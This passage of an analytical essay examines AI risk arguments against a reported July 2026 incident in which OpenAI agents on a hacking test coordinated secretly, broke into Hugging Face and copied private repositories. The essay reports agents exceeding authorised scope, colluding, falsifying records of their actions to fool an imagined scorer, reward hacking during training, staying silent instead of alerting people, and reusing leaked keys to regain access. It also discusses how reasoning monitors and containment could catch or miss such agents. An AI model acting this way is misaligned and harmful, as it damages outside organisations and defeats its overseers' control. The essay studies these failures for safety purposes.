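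However, somebody had already identified the ten failures, and the hardest part may be finding a failure that a system is hiding. A remedy can also hide a problem without fixing it. Carlsmith warned that penalising a model for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. Much the same thing happened later when OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating. Automated researchers whose success is measured by how a model behaves in tests would also have an incentive to hide problems rather than fix them, and if they were misaligned themselves, people would have to check their work too.

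These experiments make it plausible that a company could build a misaligned system that looks good enough to use, which is one half of the third premise. They are weaker evidence for the other half, that an aligned system would be much harder to build, because several of the faults disappeared after fairly simple changes to training. Nobody has yet tested those changes on a system capable of disempowering people, and Carlsmith's argument depends on how well they would work on one.

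## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

Researchers in those experiments had planted the faults or at least knew roughly where to look. In July 2026, a fault that nobody had planned harmed another company when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

### What happened

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent has to use a known weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company had trained this model for persistence and for working with other agents, and did not intend to release it. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, though OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test.

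OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but on 8 July some began leaving messages for one another on an internal system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July.

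The agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police without knowing who was responsible, then disclosed it publicly on 16 July. On 20 July, while looking into an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved. It publicly admitted this the next day, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

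### A check that did not exist

The agents' motive came from a mistaken belief about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. They didn't just submit the flags because they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine the record of their work and fail anyone who had not used the intended weakness. OpenAI had set up no such check, and as far as METR could tell, the agents could have got full marks with the flags they already had.

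Hundreds of agents instead spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer they imagined. Some learned to falsify the record of their own actions, and in about 7% of the transcripts, agents successfully tested this on a small scale. Others went to Hugging Face hoping to find files that would show how the scoring worked.

METR looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Nearly all mentioned the scorer among their reasons. It was the main reason for about 60, and getting solutions or records of other agents' attempts was the main reason for about 30. These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the reasons and METR had no time to check its work closely.

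OpenAI's report emphasizes the solutions more, saying that the agents tried to cheat by finding answers online. This overlaps with METR's account, since an agent could want both, but METR's explains more because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. In both accounts, the agents wanted a passing mark and looked for help at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

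### No self-improvement needed

Capability growth without an intelligence explosion was enough to make the attack possible, because it had produced models that could work for days and find security flaws nobody knew about. No agent redesigned its own network or built a more intelligent successor.

The agents became more effective as a group. They shared tools, set up mailboxes and invented rules for who could change what. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. METR thinks they reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with much more time. This resembles Damien Sullivan's point that companies can do things no single employee can. The gain came from cooperation and would not by itself make the next round of gains larger.

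The agents were also fast. OpenAI reports that they went from running commands in one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator-level access to several parts in under 13 hours. A company that takes days to respond will be too slow to stop an attacker like that, whether or not the attacker is becoming more intelligent.

In other respects the agents were plainly not superintelligent. Some crashed their own runs while experimenting. Others confidently predicted waves of system restarts that never happened. The whole project was based on a mistaken guess about how OpenAI marked the test.

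### Readable reasoning that nobody read in time

The strong incomprehension claim fits the incident badly, because much of the agents' reasoning was in fairly plain English that people could understand. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

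The "in time" version of the claim fits the attack much better. On this version, people can follow a mind's reasons, but too late to act on them. At ten seconds each, reading 70,000 messages and files would take one person more than eight days without sleep, and the attack ended five days after the main board began. But a supervisor would not have needed to read them all. In May an agent had left the note "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Anyone who saw it could have worked out that supposedly isolated agents were trying to communicate.

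The agents did not alert anyone either. METR searched its transcripts for agents that considered telling a person about the hacking or cheating, and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to report but didn't look for one.

Even after the attack, people needed a great deal of help from AI to find out what had happened. The three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had given malicious code a harmless-sounding label, and the model's summary didn't make clear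 that the label was deceptive. The investigators didn't notice the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The safeguards on commercial models hindered Hugging Face's own investigation because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to put about 17,600 recorded events in order.

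OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is believable, given how openly the agents wrote, but OpenAI made that judgement knowing what to look for. Such monitoring also depends on agents continuing to write openly. These agents went to great lengths to falsify their actions but showed no sign of trying to falsify their thoughts. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. A company that responded by penalising bad thoughts in training could lose the kind of evidence that helped people understand this incident.

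### Where the goal came from

The argument from misaligned objectives fits the attack best. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability, but the agents tried to pass the test by any method they thought would work. Wiener had warned about this kind of mismatch.

OpenAI traced part of this to training. Its review found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that led to the research model. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which the page didn't allow. The agent took control of the machine it was working on and changed the time from there, which also earned a reward. Like the program that drove its boat in circles, these agents learned from a reward that favoured something their makers did not want.

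OpenAI had trained its models to work together through a tool made for the purpose, and believes they went on to cooperate in situations where they should have worked alone. This cooperation is more like the case of the program that learned to run right instead of getting the coin, since cooperating had been correct in the original setting.

The marking scheme may have contributed too. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined it in the autumn. According to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a *Fortune* article, they found that an agent that could not solve its task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. If a pass is worth 1 and the chance of getting away with cheating is s, then cheating is worth s and honesty is worth nothing. If getting caught cost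 c, cheating would pay only when

s > c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of nine, an agent would need better than a 90% chance of success. But this remedy works only if s is already low, so somebody has to be good at catching cheats.

The agents' behavior only partly fit the instrumental convergence thesis. Two thirds of the 100 agents showed a general interest in obtaining passwords or shared computing systems, which are useful for almost any goal. But many agents did not protect themselves. They volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, to gather information for the others. One that agreed to give up its run reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Most such volunteers thought the scorer would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. Others helped even when it brought them no benefit.

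Unlike the paperclip machine, which pursues one fixed goal, the agents were trying both to pass and to help their peers, and they kept some scruples. One refused to join what it recognised as malicious activity. Another, which METR thinks probably took part in the attack, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because that would be social engineering, meaning tricking a person into granting access. It is unclear whether this is reassuring, since the agents' scruples rarely stopped the hacking.

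### A failure of containment and supervision

Many people would describe the incident more simply, as a company carelessly running dangerous software. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's own report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | Agents go on using the message board into June |
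| 27 June | Staff trace an alert to ExploitGym agents that are using a message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity puts an internal system out of action, and staff find that someone has taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI repairs the system and resumes testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | A new alert leads to ExploitGym | OpenAI stops the test and connects it with Hugging Face the next day |

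California later sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was foreseeable, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. He says OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but chose to run them in a flawed test environment without enough supervision.

The evidence for this reading is strong. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and kept it stopped, the July attack would almost certainly not have happened. The conditions were also unusually bad. No model that OpenAI tried had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI's early experiments suggest that an easy change, running the agents with the software and standing instructions it uses in its products, can reduce their tendency to break into systems more than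 a hundredfold. A few agents could still do a lot of harm, because single agents made several of the key discoveries and then shared them.

Poor containment let the agents reach Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why they tried. Agents that gave up on impossible tasks would have left it alone, even with the same access. The attack required both the poor containment and the agents' goals. Bonta is asking who was responsible, and for that question the supervision matters most, since OpenAI could have stopped the test and Hugging Face could not. For whether it will happen again, there is more reason to worry about the goals, because containment has to work every time against systems that are getting better at finding its flaws.

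Later reports cast doubt on OpenAI's claim that the incident was an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times and had made only 27 of these cases public, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays NBC News. *Fortune* counted over 100 incidents of agents from leading laboratories escaping their test environments and attacking outside organisations. The lawsuit presents one side's case, and neither count shows how serious most of the incidents were. But OpenAI itself says it is difficult to make sure every training task has a proper solution, so impossible tasks, at least, aren't rare.

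OpenAI's behaviour also changed. In late September, about two weeks after Amodei's call to slow AI development, it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety problems.

### From these agents to more capable ones

This one incident refutes the idea that only a superintelligence could knowingly exceed its permission and harm outsiders in pursuit of an unintended goal, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often this will happen. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority ever used the board. But of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined the attack. An agent's behaviour evidently depended heavily on what it saw other agents doing.

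It is also unknown how much further these agents would have gone. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded investigating whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and how training had produced their behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should cover both questions and could take weeks or months.

A more capable system with the same goal might have caused less visible harm. It could have guessed that nobody was checking its methods, submitted the flags and left Hugging Face alone. OpenAI would then have seen an excellent score and might have noticed a problem only because the system had "solved" impossible tasks. The damage an agent does is therefore an unreliable measure of how far its goals differ from its makers'.

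The way the attack ended is also weak evidence that people could stop a more capable system. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, including all the main coordinators that METR had identified. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, and some of them noted that their passwords no longer worked and waited. The agents had made no serious effort to keep themselves running. But on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems.
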